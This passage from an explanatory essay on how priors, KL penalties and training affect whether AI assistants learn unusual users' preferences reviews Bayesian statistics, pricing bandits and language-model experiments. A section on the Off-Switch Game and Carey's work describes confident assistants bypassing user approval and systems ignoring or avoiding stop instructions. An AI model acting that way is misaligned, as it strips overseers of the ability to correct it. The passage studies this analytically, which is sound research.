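The first term does not depend on m. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when m and t are identical, so the best possible model is t. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof.

Korbak and colleagues observe that t has the form of Bayes' rule, with ref(y) as the prior and exp(r(y)/λ) as the likelihood. The prior is over responses, not users' values. But if the reference model rarely produces the kind of answer that suits a particular user, that answer starts with a low prior probability, just as an improbable set of values would in a prior over values.

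Suppose the reference model gives a response with probability 0.0001, and all other responses have equal rewards. To reach a probability of one half, the response needs a reward advantage of λ × ln 9,999, or about 9.2λ, where λ is the weight on the KL penalty. Starting from 0.01, it would need about 4.6λ, and starting from zero, no advantage would be enough. The reward advantage stays fixed during training, whereas a Bayesian assistant gains evidence with every choice the user makes. With an advantage of 5λ, a response that starts at 0.0001 ends up with a probability of about 1.5%, however long training continues.

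Lowering λ gives the reward more weight, but whether this helps an unusual user depends on whose preferences the reward reflects. In the table, the reference model gives the answer this user wants 10% of the time and one alternative the rest of the time. The user's answer earns 0.5 more reward than the alternative when the reward is based on the user's own choices, and 0.5 less when it is based on the average rater's.

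| λ | Probability of the user's answer, own reward | Probability of the user's answer, average rater's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | under 0.001% |

Most training uses the average rater's reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under idealised conditions the usual reward model ranks responses like a Borda count, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers a few people like very much. Halpern, Micha and colleagues add that training can magnify small differences in reward when the penalty that holds the model near its defaults is weak.

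In practice, training rarely reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit penalty often gave much the same result as stopping training once the model had moved a set distance from its starting point. Stopping early therefore also keeps the model near its defaults.

### Counting evidence at less than its full value

Bayes' rule can itself be derived from a KL penalty. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews the result that the posterior is the distribution that minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the data plus the KL divergence from the prior. Multiplying that divergence by λ has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power 1/λ. Statisticians often do this directly, using what they call a power posterior:

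P(values | choices) ∝ P(values) × P(choices | values)^w

The update is Bayes' rule when w = 1 and leaves the prior unchanged when w = 0. At w = 0.5, each choice changes the log odds by half as much, so the delay doubles. In the 60–40 case, it rises from 57 choices to 113.

Statisticians accept this drawback because their models are usually wrong in some way. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated data around a flat line. About half the points had random noise and the others lay exactly on the line, but the model assumed equal noise everywhere. Given 100 points and a choice of polynomials up to degree 50, ordinary Bayesian inference fitted a needlessly wavy curve and predicted badly. In their experiments, more data could shift the posterior toward more complex curves.

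Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the power by checking how well the posterior predicts each new observation. In this example it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did almost as well as ordinary Bayes. An assistant using a power of 0.4 throughout would need 142 choices instead of 57, whereas one using SafeBayes would have reason to slow down only when its predictions were failing.

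Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, justify the power differently. Suppose someone tests whether a coin is fair, but recording errors make heads appear 51% of the time. With enough throws, ordinary Bayesian inference becomes certain that the coin is biased. Miller and Dunson instead ask only that the true record be close to the observed one. This is approximately the same as replacing the number of observations n with

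1 / (1/n + 1/α)

where α is smaller when the designer expects larger errors. For errors of about two percentage points, α is 1,250, so even a million throws count as fewer than 1,250. The method then continues to favour a fair coin at 51% heads, but it still detects a bias at 56%.

With a larger tolerance, the cap can turn a delay into a permanent failure. Suppose a designer thinks the choice model may be wrong by about ten percentage points and sets α at 50. In the 60–40 case, each choice provides 0.081 nats, so the cap limits the total from all the user's choices to about 4.1 nats, but the assistant needs 4.6. The probability it assigns to the user liking long flights therefore levels off at about 37%, and it keeps recommending short ones. A tolerance of five points would only have lengthened the wait from 57 choices to about 79.

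Miller and Dunson acknowledge that their posterior can be too spread out if the model is more accurate than the designer feared. Down-weighting also does not correct a wrong choice model. Jewson explains that a lower power widens the posterior but does not change where it is centred. An assistant that interprets a preference for long flights as carelessness will therefore reach the same wrong conclusion more slowly. The user still gets the wrong flights, although the designer has more time to notice the error.

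How to choose the power applied to the likelihood remains an open question, according to *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026). In an assistant, a low power protects users against an inaccurate model of how they make choices, but it also delays the recognition of unusual values. To set the power sensibly, a designer needs some idea of which problem is more common.

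### Starting again in every conversation

An assistant that discards what it has learned at the end of each conversation returns to its prior and repeats the whole delay in the next one. In the 90–10 case, a user who likes long flights gets about forty poor recommendations over ten long conversations instead of four.

The problem is worse in short conversations. If the odds start at 99 to 1 against a preference for long flights, two long picks raise the odds in favor only to 81 to 99, so the assistant still recommends a short flight. Someone who books two long flights per conversation could make 200 such choices over a hundred conversations without the assistant ever recommending a long one. The full record would be overwhelming evidence of the preference, but the assistant sees only one conversation at a time.

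Partial forgetting has a similar effect. A designer might let old evidence fade because people's tastes change. If past evidence loses 5% of its weight with each new choice, the total weight never exceeds that of 20 fresh choices. That is more than enough in the 90–10 case, but in the 60–40 case it provides only 1.6 nats on average, and the assistant needs 4.6.

A user can avoid most of these delays by saying "I like long flights" at the start or saving that sentence in a profile. This works only if the model can adjust its behavior to that statement, and training can damage that ability.

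### Training a model toward one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this with 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six cultural-value dimensions, such as individual autonomy against loyalty to a group. In one question, the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open reflects how comfortable a person is with uncertainty.

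For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, for twelve runs in total. They used 1,417 questions for training and kept the rest, including every question about work and family, for testing. Before and during training, they measured which answer the model chose by default, whether it followed each side when told to, and whether it could recognise which answer matched a description of each side. A question counted toward the last two measures only if the model succeeded for both sides.

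The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the desired answers. The starting default is 50% because the runs cover both sides of every dimension.

| Test questions | Before training | After training toward one side | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
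| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The training was meant to shift defaults, but it also unintentionally reduced steerability, which fell to 27% after 48 updates in runs that lasted at least 1,314 updates. The loss extended to work and family, topics the training questions had not covered.

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it does not recognise the matching answer, or because it recognises the answer but does not choose it. The first kind of failure was much more common, so Dierking and colleagues trained the finished models on recognition questions alone (last column of the table). Steerability returned and most of the trained default remained, although the default fell to 35% in one of the twelve runs. The researchers caution that the recognition and steering questions have similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice with that wording.

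The multiple-choice figures overstate the damage a user would notice in ordinary conversation, such as when asking for advice. The researchers also had the models answer in their own words, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When told to argue for the side that training had opposed, the untrained model scored 6.28. The trained models averaged 5.12, so they still leaned the requested way, but less strongly.

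A smaller test with questions from Pew opinion surveys gives less support to the recognition explanation. Training models toward the majority answers of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%, even though recognition had not fallen.

### A weaker penalty and a less steerable model

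The experiments also varied the KL penalty. For GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same optimum as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. Steerability stayed above 80% with the penalty weight λ at 2, but fell below 25% with λ at 0.05. The stronger penalty preserved the model's ability to take the other side, though the default moved almost completely to the trained side in both cases.

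A penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves whatever that model can do, including its ability to represent minority views if it still has that ability. Here, the reference model could already follow both sides on about 88% of the questions (the figure for Llama-3.1), and the reward favoured only one side, so staying close to the reference model helped. In the earlier example with a starting probability of 0.0001, staying close was an obstacle because the reference model hardly ever gave the unusual answer.

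The RLHF results on Llama-3.1 are mixed. In multiple choice, a weaker penalty again made steerability fall faster. In free text, however, models trained with the weaker penalty (λ = 0.001) ended with a higher average score for following instructions, 5.38 compared with 4.31 at λ = 0.1. Some of the multiple-choice measurements are also less reliable, because at λ = 0.1 the models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%. The DPO runs are therefore better evidence that a weak penalty reduces steerability, but they involve only one model.

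Even when raters disagreed, training usually moved the model's default to the majority's side. When the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions, RLHF with a very weak penalty still moved the default to that side on 93% of test questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55–45 split, it did so on 70%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this, in which a trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that it can happen even if the reward model represents the population perfectly and the penalty is substantial. Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model gives A only 1% of the time. With λ at 1, the trained model gives A about 0.7% of the time. The trained model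 never gives A if the reference model never does.

In tests on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two older models, the reference model often gave one response in a pair nearly all of the probability. Xiao and colleagues suspect that response length is partly why, since longer texts usually have much lower probabilities. This weakens the link between low probability and minority views. A particular long answer may be extremely improbable even though the opinion it expresses is common, because the model can express that opinion in many other ways.

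Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses. At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to exp(reward), so an answer that 40% of people prefer to its only alternative appears 40% of the time. The reference model no longer affects the result, but without it the trained model may produce nonsense. They therefore keep the ordinary penalty for any response whose reference probability is below a threshold. This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. However, unusual answers can also fall below the threshold and keep the penalty, even though removing it would help them most.

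Dierking and colleagues propose a different correction. The developer sets a target for how often each perspective should appear by default, and a second penalty discourages departures from it. If ordinary training would leave a minority view with a 0.1% share and the target is 30%, the theoretical optimum with the weights they used is about 29%. In two preliminary runs, the models moved only part of the way to their targets, with the KL divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24 in one and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. They did not test whether these models were easier to steer.

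A model can also match a population's preferences and still serve individual users poorly. If 40% of users want answer A and the model gives it 40% of the time, each of those users gets an answer they don't want 60% of the time. They need a model that changes its answer once it has learned who is asking.

### Training for steerability

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models learn from examples in a prompt. In one kind of task, the model sees some of a person's survey answers and has to predict the next. They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7. On tests of general ability, where the examples only cue a skill the model already has, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

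Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that instruction tuning may create "very strong priors" that examples can hardly override. They suggest too much training on tasks with a single right answer as another possible cause. The released models differ from their pretrained versions in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause, whereas Dierking and colleagues' controlled runs can. But the comparison covers far more kinds of task and shows that the loss occurs in models that developers trained for general use.

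Spectrum Tuning trains a pretrained model on sequences of outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to many questions. The model has to predict each answer from the ones before it. To do well, it must spread its probability widely at first and narrow it as the answers accumulate, as a Bayesian learner with a broad prior does.

On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the resulting models had a lower log-loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in only three comparisons, worsened in two and stayed about the same in the rest. The method therefore improved the models' probabilities more than their choice of answers.

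One of the new tasks was predicting a user's choice of flight. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 had a log-loss of 4.06, which means it gave the user's actual choice a probability of 1.7% on (geometric) average. The pretrained version gave it 27%, and Spectrum Tuning raised this to 34%. But if each round offers three flights, as in Qiu and colleagues' version of the task, random guessing would give it 33%. Accuracy was 40% after Spectrum Tuning and 41% for both of the other versions. The training made the model much less overconfident, but no better at working out which flights the user liked.

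## Assistants too confident to ask

In most of the calculations so far, the assistant saw the user's choices regardless of what it believed. But an assistant's prior also affects what evidence it gets, because the assistant relies on that prior to decide when to ask a question and which flights to offer. A prior that assigns low probability to a user's values can keep the assistant from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

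### What a question is worth

Suppose an assistant books trips for a user who accepts every booking. A wrong booking reduces the user's utility by 1, and the interruption of a question about flight length reduces it by 0.05. The user would answer the question truthfully. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.01 to the user liking long flights.

If the assistant considers only the next trip, the expected loss from booking a short flight without asking is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Asking first has a loss of 0.05, so the assistant doesn't ask. Either kind of user would accept the short flight, so the probability that this user likes long flights stays at 0.01. The assistant repeats the calculation before the next trip and gets the same result. A user who likes long flights gets the wrong booking every time, although a single question would have prevented it.

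One answer serves all later trips, so an assistant that plans further ahead values the question more.

| Trips planned for | Expected cost of not asking at 0.01 | Asks if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |

An assistant that plans for 100 trips asks unless it puts the probability that the user likes long flights below 0.0005. Below that, not asking leads to a smaller average loss, provided the prior is right. But suppose the designers set the probability at 0.0001 and 30% of users like long flights. The average user then loses 30 over 100 trips, when asking would have meant a loss of only 0.05. The records don't reveal the mistake, because the assistant asks nobody and everybody accepts its choices. The designers could discover it by having the assistant question one user in a hundred at random, whatever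 probability it assigns, at an average loss of 0.0005 per user.

Planning ahead may not be enough if answers are unreliable. Suppose each answer is right nine times in ten. One "long" answer raises the probability from 1% to 8%, and a second raises it to 45%, so the assistant would still book short flights after both. If it evaluates questions one at a time, the first has no value even over 100 trips, because no answer to it could change a booking. The assistant has to evaluate three questions together. Asking up to three times and stopping at the first "short" loses about 0.06 on average from the asking and gains about 0.63 over 100 trips.

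The example pessimistically assumes that the user never complains. If users object to an unwanted flight one time in five, the assistant finds out after five wrong bookings on average. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, the same as the loss from asking. If users object more often, an assistant can reasonably not ask and wait for complaints, though the few who like long flights will still get some bad trips.

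### Sellers who stop learning

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, using the example of a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) treated the seller's choice of price like a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player learns about a machine only by playing it. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise the result that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand.

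Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended this to a much wider class of problems. They showed that beliefs settle under general conditions, but not always on the truth, and that in some cases the best strategy leaves learning incomplete. This happens to the booking assistant when the probability is below 0.0005. If it gives each trip 1% less weight than the one before, it in effect plans for 100 trips, and it never asks even if the user travels for ever.

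Learning can also stop even when the seller sees every customer's decision. In an example by Harrison and colleagues, the seller considers two hypotheses about demand. The best price is 0.78 under the first and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both predict that half the customers will buy, so sales at that price don't help the seller tell which hypothesis is right. A seller who always maximises expected profit on the next sale will charge 1 on reaching a belief that the second hypothesis has a probability of two thirds. Sales at that price don't change the belief, so the seller keeps charging 1.

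This matters because sellers often arrive at that belief. Starting from even odds, the seller's belief converges to two thirds with certainty if the second hypothesis is true, and with probability one half if the first is true. The seller then earns 6% to 8% less than it could on every sale. The loss is small because a price of 1 is a compromise between the two best prices. The booking assistant has no such compromise available, so an unusual user loses the full value of every trip.

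Harrison and colleagues tested a remedy in which the seller charges a different price whenever the belief comes close to two thirds. With the best settings, the total loss over 2,000 sales equaled the ideal profit from about four sales. When the experimental price was 1, where the hypotheses predict the same result, the loss equaled the profit from 113 to 144 sales. Experiments therefore help only if the hypotheses predict different results. In another example, a seller who never experiments still learns quickly, because the most profitable price jumps past the uninformative one as the belief changes.

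### Dogmatic priors

An agent can stop exploring even if its prior gives every hypothesis a positive probability. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The construction starts from any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as always booking the short flight. It adds a hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives the agent zero reward forever once it breaks the rule. A "dogmatic" prior gives this hypothesis a high probability. While the agent follows the rule, the normal and punishing hypotheses predict the same observations, so no observation can change their relative probabilities.

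Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let the odds of the normal hypothesis against the punishing one be ε to 1. Breaking the rule is then worth at most

ε / (1 + ε)

which is less than ε. If the agent expects more than ε from keeping to the rule, it keeps to it. With ε at 0.05, the normal hypothesis has a probability of about 4.8%, and a rule that earns just over 5% of the maximum reward is enough to prevent any exploration. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a dogmatic prior can fix the agent on any slot machine that pays something on average.

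Priors do much less damage when a learner only has to predict. Leike and Hutter note that a different prior then changes the number of errors only by a constant, much as a prior of 1% in the earlier example meant at most six wrong predictions. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own actions, but not of actions it never takes. Similarly, the silent booking assistant correctly predicts every time that the user will accept the short flight, but it doesn't learn how the user would answer a question it never asks.

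These priors are adversarial constructions that a designer is unlikely to write down. A milder and more plausible version is the belief that users abandon assistants that ask questions. An assistant built on that belief asks none, so it never collects evidence about whether users mind.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests that added exploration can ease the problem, for instance through Thompson sampling, the randomised method that Liu and Li studied. But the prior still determines how much the assistant explores. If the assistant starts with a 1% prior that a user likes long flights, a user who does like them has only a 39% chance of getting one in the first 50 trips. A rule that the assistant asks every new user once does not depend on the prior.

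### Lists that confirm the assistant's belief

An assistant can still learn slowly when it lets the user choose from a list of flights, because the assistant decides which flights to list. Suppose it shows only flights from the shortest tenth of the duration scale. Even a user from the 90–10 case then picks the longer flight only about 55% of the time, and the assistant needs about 190 choices, instead of 3, to reach even odds.

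This assistant is slow, but it interprets the choices correctly. An assistant that records the user's bookings but not the other options would misinterpret many of them. It would treat a short flight picked from a list of short flights as though the user had turned down long ones. In the 90–10 case, each such booking multiplies the odds against "likes long flights" by 9, so ten bookings raise the odds from 99 to 1 to about 345 billion to 1. If the assistant then offered a free choice, the user would have to pick the long flight 13 times in a row to change its view, compared with 3 times at the start.

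Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error, in which a learner is wrong about the options a person had. Here, though, the assistant's own belief removed the options. Each false confirmation also makes a long flight less likely to appear on the next list.

The error can spread to other users if the designer uses these records to set the next prior. Even if 30% of customers like long flights, every recorded booking is for a short one, so the new prior assigns a lower probability to liking long flights than the old one did. The assistant's acceptance rate also looks excellent. Designers can prevent most of this by including one long flight in the list shown to each user and recording the whole list. A typical user spends a moment scrolling past the long flight, and the assistant can again learn from users' choices between long and short flights.

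### Why a confident assistant does not defer

An assistant can propose an action and wait for approval instead of asking what a user likes. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot gains by doing this. The robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off.

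If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. For a robot that would otherwise act, the gain from waiting is

P(U < 0) × average size of the loss when U < 0

The gain from waiting is the harm the robot expects the human to prevent, and it shrinks very fast as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean 1. The gain is 0.083 with a standard deviation of 1, 0.004 with 0.5, and about 0.000002 with 0.25. If waiting lowers utility by 0.05, the robot waits only in the first case, though the action may be equally bad for the human in all three.

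When users make mistakes, a confident assistant may act without waiting for approval, even if the delay does no harm. Suppose a good booking is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and the user approves or rejects wrongly with probability e. If the assistant thinks its booking is bad with probability p, waiting prevents an expected loss of p × (1 − e) and forgoes an expected gain of (1 − p) × e. Waiting is better only if p is greater than e, so an assistant with a p of 0.01 that expects users to err 5% of the time books without approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people err less when more is at stake, and still find that a robot sure of its judgement may bypass an unreliable human.

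An assistant is sometimes right to disregard a user's objection. For example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But when an unusual user rejects what nearly everyone wants, the rejection can look like a mistake. An assistant that assigns a low prior probability to the user's values has the same reason to disregard the user's objection as the car has to disregard the toddler's.

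Making the assistant less certain can make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a more basic objection. The result that a robot gains by deferring assumes that its prior and its model of rewards are correct, but people most need an off switch when these are wrong. Carey describes systems with a faulty reward function that ignore an instruction to stop, and argues for designs in which obeying it depends on one small, verified component. Even such a design can fail if the system can avoid situations where it would receive the instruction. In the flight example, a fixed rule that the user must confirm each payment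 would work whatever the assistant believed, provided the assistant could not pay by another route.

### Users who do the exploring

A greedy assistant, which acts on its best current estimate and never experiments on purpose, can do better than these examples suggest. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analysed a language model that learns from many users' preferences among its answers. In this setting, every user's reward function is a weighted sum of the same hidden features. The model has to learn the features from everyone's choices and each user's weights from that user's choices.

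Kang measures regret, the reward users lose when the model's top-ranked answer is not their best one. The greedy learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs, if the users are diverse enough that between them they care about every aspect of the answers that can change which one is best. A traveller who likes long flights, for example, helps the model learn something about flights that it could not have learned from people who ignore duration. If the users are not diverse enough, worst-case total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for any learner in a broad class that includes the greedy one.

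The theorem means that unusual users can be a source of information for the whole system, which is encouraging for developers with varied users but less reassuring for the unusual users themselves. A model that is wrong about only 1% of users predicts the pooled choices almost as well as the correct model. Kang's limit on regret grows roughly with the inverse square of that difference in predictive accuracy, so a difference 100 times smaller raises the limit about 10,000-fold. Actual regret may be far below the limit. Most of the regret in Kang's simulation came early, but the run had 400,000 rounds for ten users, or about 40,000 each, so the early rounds alone could outnumber the flights a person takes in a lifetime.

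The learner is also less greedy than the booking assistant. The booking assistant always books its single best guess, while the learner draws its answers at random from an adjusted version of a reference model, so it has some chance of giving any answer the reference model can give.

### Priors that choose the questions

Other systems choose their questions deliberately. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) built a program that always asks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most, and trained a small language model to imitate it. In one task, the model asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends another film. On a scale where 0 is the user's favourite and 1 is the least liked, training improved the average recommendation from 0.50 to 0.10. Models trained on questions chosen this way consistently did better than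 models trained on random questions.

The program's prior in these tests covered the possible users evenly. With a confident prior, the same rule can postpone the question an unusual user most needs to be asked. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.01 to the user's unusual preference about flight length, a truthful answer about it provides only 0.056 nats of information on average. An answer about window or aisle seats, where the assistant starts at even odds, provides 0.69 nats, twelve times as much. The rule doesn't account for a wrong flight mattering more than a wrong seat. If the assistant can ask only five questions and is less certain about five other preferences, it never asks about flight length.

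A better prior can direct questions to where they are needed. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry objects. A person demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but give little thought to how close the mug comes to someone nearby. A standard learner draws conclusions about both, then uses its first questions to correct what it concluded about distance from the person nearby.

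Merker and colleagues' robot keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated well and discards what it learned about those the person neglected. It assumes a weight close to zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. It then focuses its questions on the neglected features. In simulation, this prior beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real people, the prior also helped, and so did telling participants which features to attend to. Using both worked better than either alone.

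Much of the benefit comes from removing unjustified confidence, so it depends on the robot sorting the features correctly. If the robot puts a feature that matters in the irrelevant group, the prior keeps that feature's weight near zero and the robot has little reason to ask about it. The explanations can make this worse, because the robot uses them to tell the person to compare options only on the neglected features, then interprets the answers as though the person had considered nothing else. If a flight assistant wrongly classed duration as irrelevant and told a traveller to consider only price, it would learn nothing from her answers about how long she likes to fly.

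## What language-model assistants assume about a user

For most of the assistants discussed so far, a designer could state the prior as numbers. Nobody writes down a language model's prior, so researchers have to infer it from the model's recommendations or its answers to questions about users. Qiu and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, running their flight task with eight language models, 720 human volunteers and an exact Bayesian assistant.

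### Five rounds without progress

After each of the five rounds with a simulated flyer, the researchers tested the models on 100 new sets of three flights. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time after both the first round and the fifth, close to guessing and far below the Bayesian assistant's 81%. The best language model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45% to 58%, so it needed five rounds to do as well as the Bayesian assistant did after one. The volunteers, who played the assistant for 48 of the 624 flyers, improved from 39% to 47%. In one case the paper describes, most of them kept recommending the cheapest flight to a flyer who cared mainly about leaving early.

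Gemma's average accuracy hides large differences between flyers. Qiu and colleagues asked the model for its prior, measured how far each flyer's preferences were from its mean, and fitted a straight line relating that distance to accuracy after five rounds. Accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points per unit of distance. The distances ran up to about 2, so the fitted accuracy was about 20 points lower for the farthest flyers than for the nearest. Since the average was only 37%, Gemma probably did worse than guessing for the farthest flyers. The exact assistant's accuracy rose by about 1 point per unit of distance.

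The distance is a rough measure because it relies on Gemma's stated prior, and Qiu and colleagues did this analysis only for Gemma. Gemini 1.5 Pro leans more clearly toward cheap, short and early flights, so it would be a more natural model to test for worse results among flyers who want the opposite.

### The prior, the updating or the recommendation

Gemma's slope could come from a strong prior or from a failure to learn from the flyer's choices. Gemma was no more accurate in the thirty-round test, which is evidence that a strong prior isn't the whole explanation.

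A prior would have to be extreme to explain that result. Suppose the flyer's true values predict each choice with a probability of 90%, and a rival hypothesis does no better than guessing among three flights. Each choice then adds ln(0.9/0.33), or about 1 nat, of evidence for the true values. Thirty choices could overcome prior odds of nearly nine trillion to one, and Gemma's prior is unlikely to have been that extreme for most flyers. Gemma also did no better when the researchers chose sets of flights that revealed more about the flyer, although the most revealing sets made the exact assistant almost perfect.

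Another test exposed a fault unrelated to learning. Qiu and colleagues told Gemma, in words, what the exact assistant had concluded about the flyer, but Gemma's recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. When the researchers instead asked Gemma to rate the flyer's preferences and let a simple program choose the flight from those ratings, accuracy was 62%. Gemma had picked up much of what it was told but often failed to use it to choose the right flight. To a user, a model that is bad at comparing flights looks just as slow to adapt as one with a strong prior.

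Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed language models sequences of flips from biased coins and attributed most of the models' error to their priors. The models often started with wrong expectations but revised them broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and the flips influenced them more than explicit instructions about the coin's bias did. On this account, an unusual user would only have to supply enough evidence for an assistant to learn their values.

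The two results are compatible because the tasks are different. In the coin task, there is one unknown quantity, every flip gives direct evidence about it, and the model only has to continue the sequence with the right frequencies. In the flight task, each choice depends on four unknown weights at once, and the model has to apply what it learns about them to flights it has not seen. Learning a person's values is more like the flight task, so the coin results are weak evidence that a model will learn those values from choices.

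### Training a model to update

Qiu and colleagues tried to fix how language models update their estimates of a user's preferences, using a method they call Bayesian teaching. They recorded 6,240 conversations between simulated flyers and the exact Bayesian assistant, then trained language models to imitate the assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained other copies on recommendations from an "oracle" that always picked the flight the flyer wanted. The table shows the results for Gemma.

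| What Gemma learned to imitate | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 37% | 37% |
| The oracle | 50% | 61% |
| The oracle, with 40% of its answers replaced by random wrong ones | 40% | 45% |
| Bayesian assistant with Gemma's own stated prior | 51% | 71% |
| Bayesian assistant with the opposite prior | 50% | 66% |
| Bayesian assistant with equal probabilities | 57% | 76% |

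The Bayesian assistant is a better teacher than the oracle, even though it makes mistakes and the oracle is always right. In the first rounds, nobody could infer the flyer's favourite from the evidence, so the oracle's answers link that evidence to conclusions it doesn't support. The Bayesian assistant's answers are the best guesses the evidence allows. Mistakes don't help in themselves, since random ones made the oracle a much worse teacher.

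The rows with different priors give the best evidence about why Gemma performed poorly. A model trained on a teacher that started from Gemma's own biased prior but updated correctly reached 71% accuracy, a gain of 34 points, compared with 39 from the best teacher. In this task, Gemma's prior lowered its accuracy much less than its failure to learn from choices and act on what it had learned. The training corrected both failures at once, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

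Bayesian teaching also nearly removed the penalty for distance. The slope changed from −10.5 to +1.5, so flyers far from the trained model's prior got slightly better recommendations than those close to it. Oracle training removed the penalty too, with a slope of +0.6 that was not statistically significant, but its overall accuracy was 15 points lower. Similar accuracy for typical and unusual users is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model learns well about either group.

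The skill carried over to tasks Gemma wasn't trained on. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations, and from 54% to 73% in a simulated web shop with real products. A copy trained on the web shop reached 84% there.

### When the users are real people

All 624 simulated flyers are equally common, which puts a model at a disadvantage if its prior favours ordinary travellers. Qiu and colleagues therefore asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. Most said they preferred cheaper flights. On simulated flyers with these stated preferences, the original Gemma was correct about 60% of the time, so its prior helped with typical customers.

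But the prior did not help Gemma learn. The researchers tested the models on new flights and used people's stated preferences to decide which flight was best. The original model did best before it had seen any choices, then got worse with each round. The Bayesian-taught model improved and overtook it. A developer who measured only first recommendations to typical customers would have preferred the original.

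People were also inconsistent, and their stated preferences predicted only 60% of their choices. The exact assistant assumes that flyers never make mistakes, so a single slip can make it rule out their true values permanently. In simulations by Tsvilodub and colleagues, its fifth-round accuracy fell from 81% to 68% when one of the flyer's choices was random, and to 42% when three were. The Bayesian-taught models were more robust to such errors, and with real people they outperformed the exact assistant they had learned from. Imitating Bayes' rule only approximately can therefore help when the choice model is wrong.

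### What the training put inside the model

A model might make good recommendations by forming beliefs about the flyer or by some shortcut. To find out which, Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the original Gemma and the copies trained on the oracle and on the Bayesian assistant.

They first trained simple linear functions, called probes, to recover the exact assistant's beliefs from each model's internal activity. In the middle layers, the beliefs about the flyer that the probes recovered were 0.25 nats from the exact assistant's for the Bayesian-taught model and 0.40 nats for the oracle-trained model. The original Gemma was no closer than a guess that gives every possible preference equal probability, which would have been off by 0.6 to 0.8 nats, depending on the feature.

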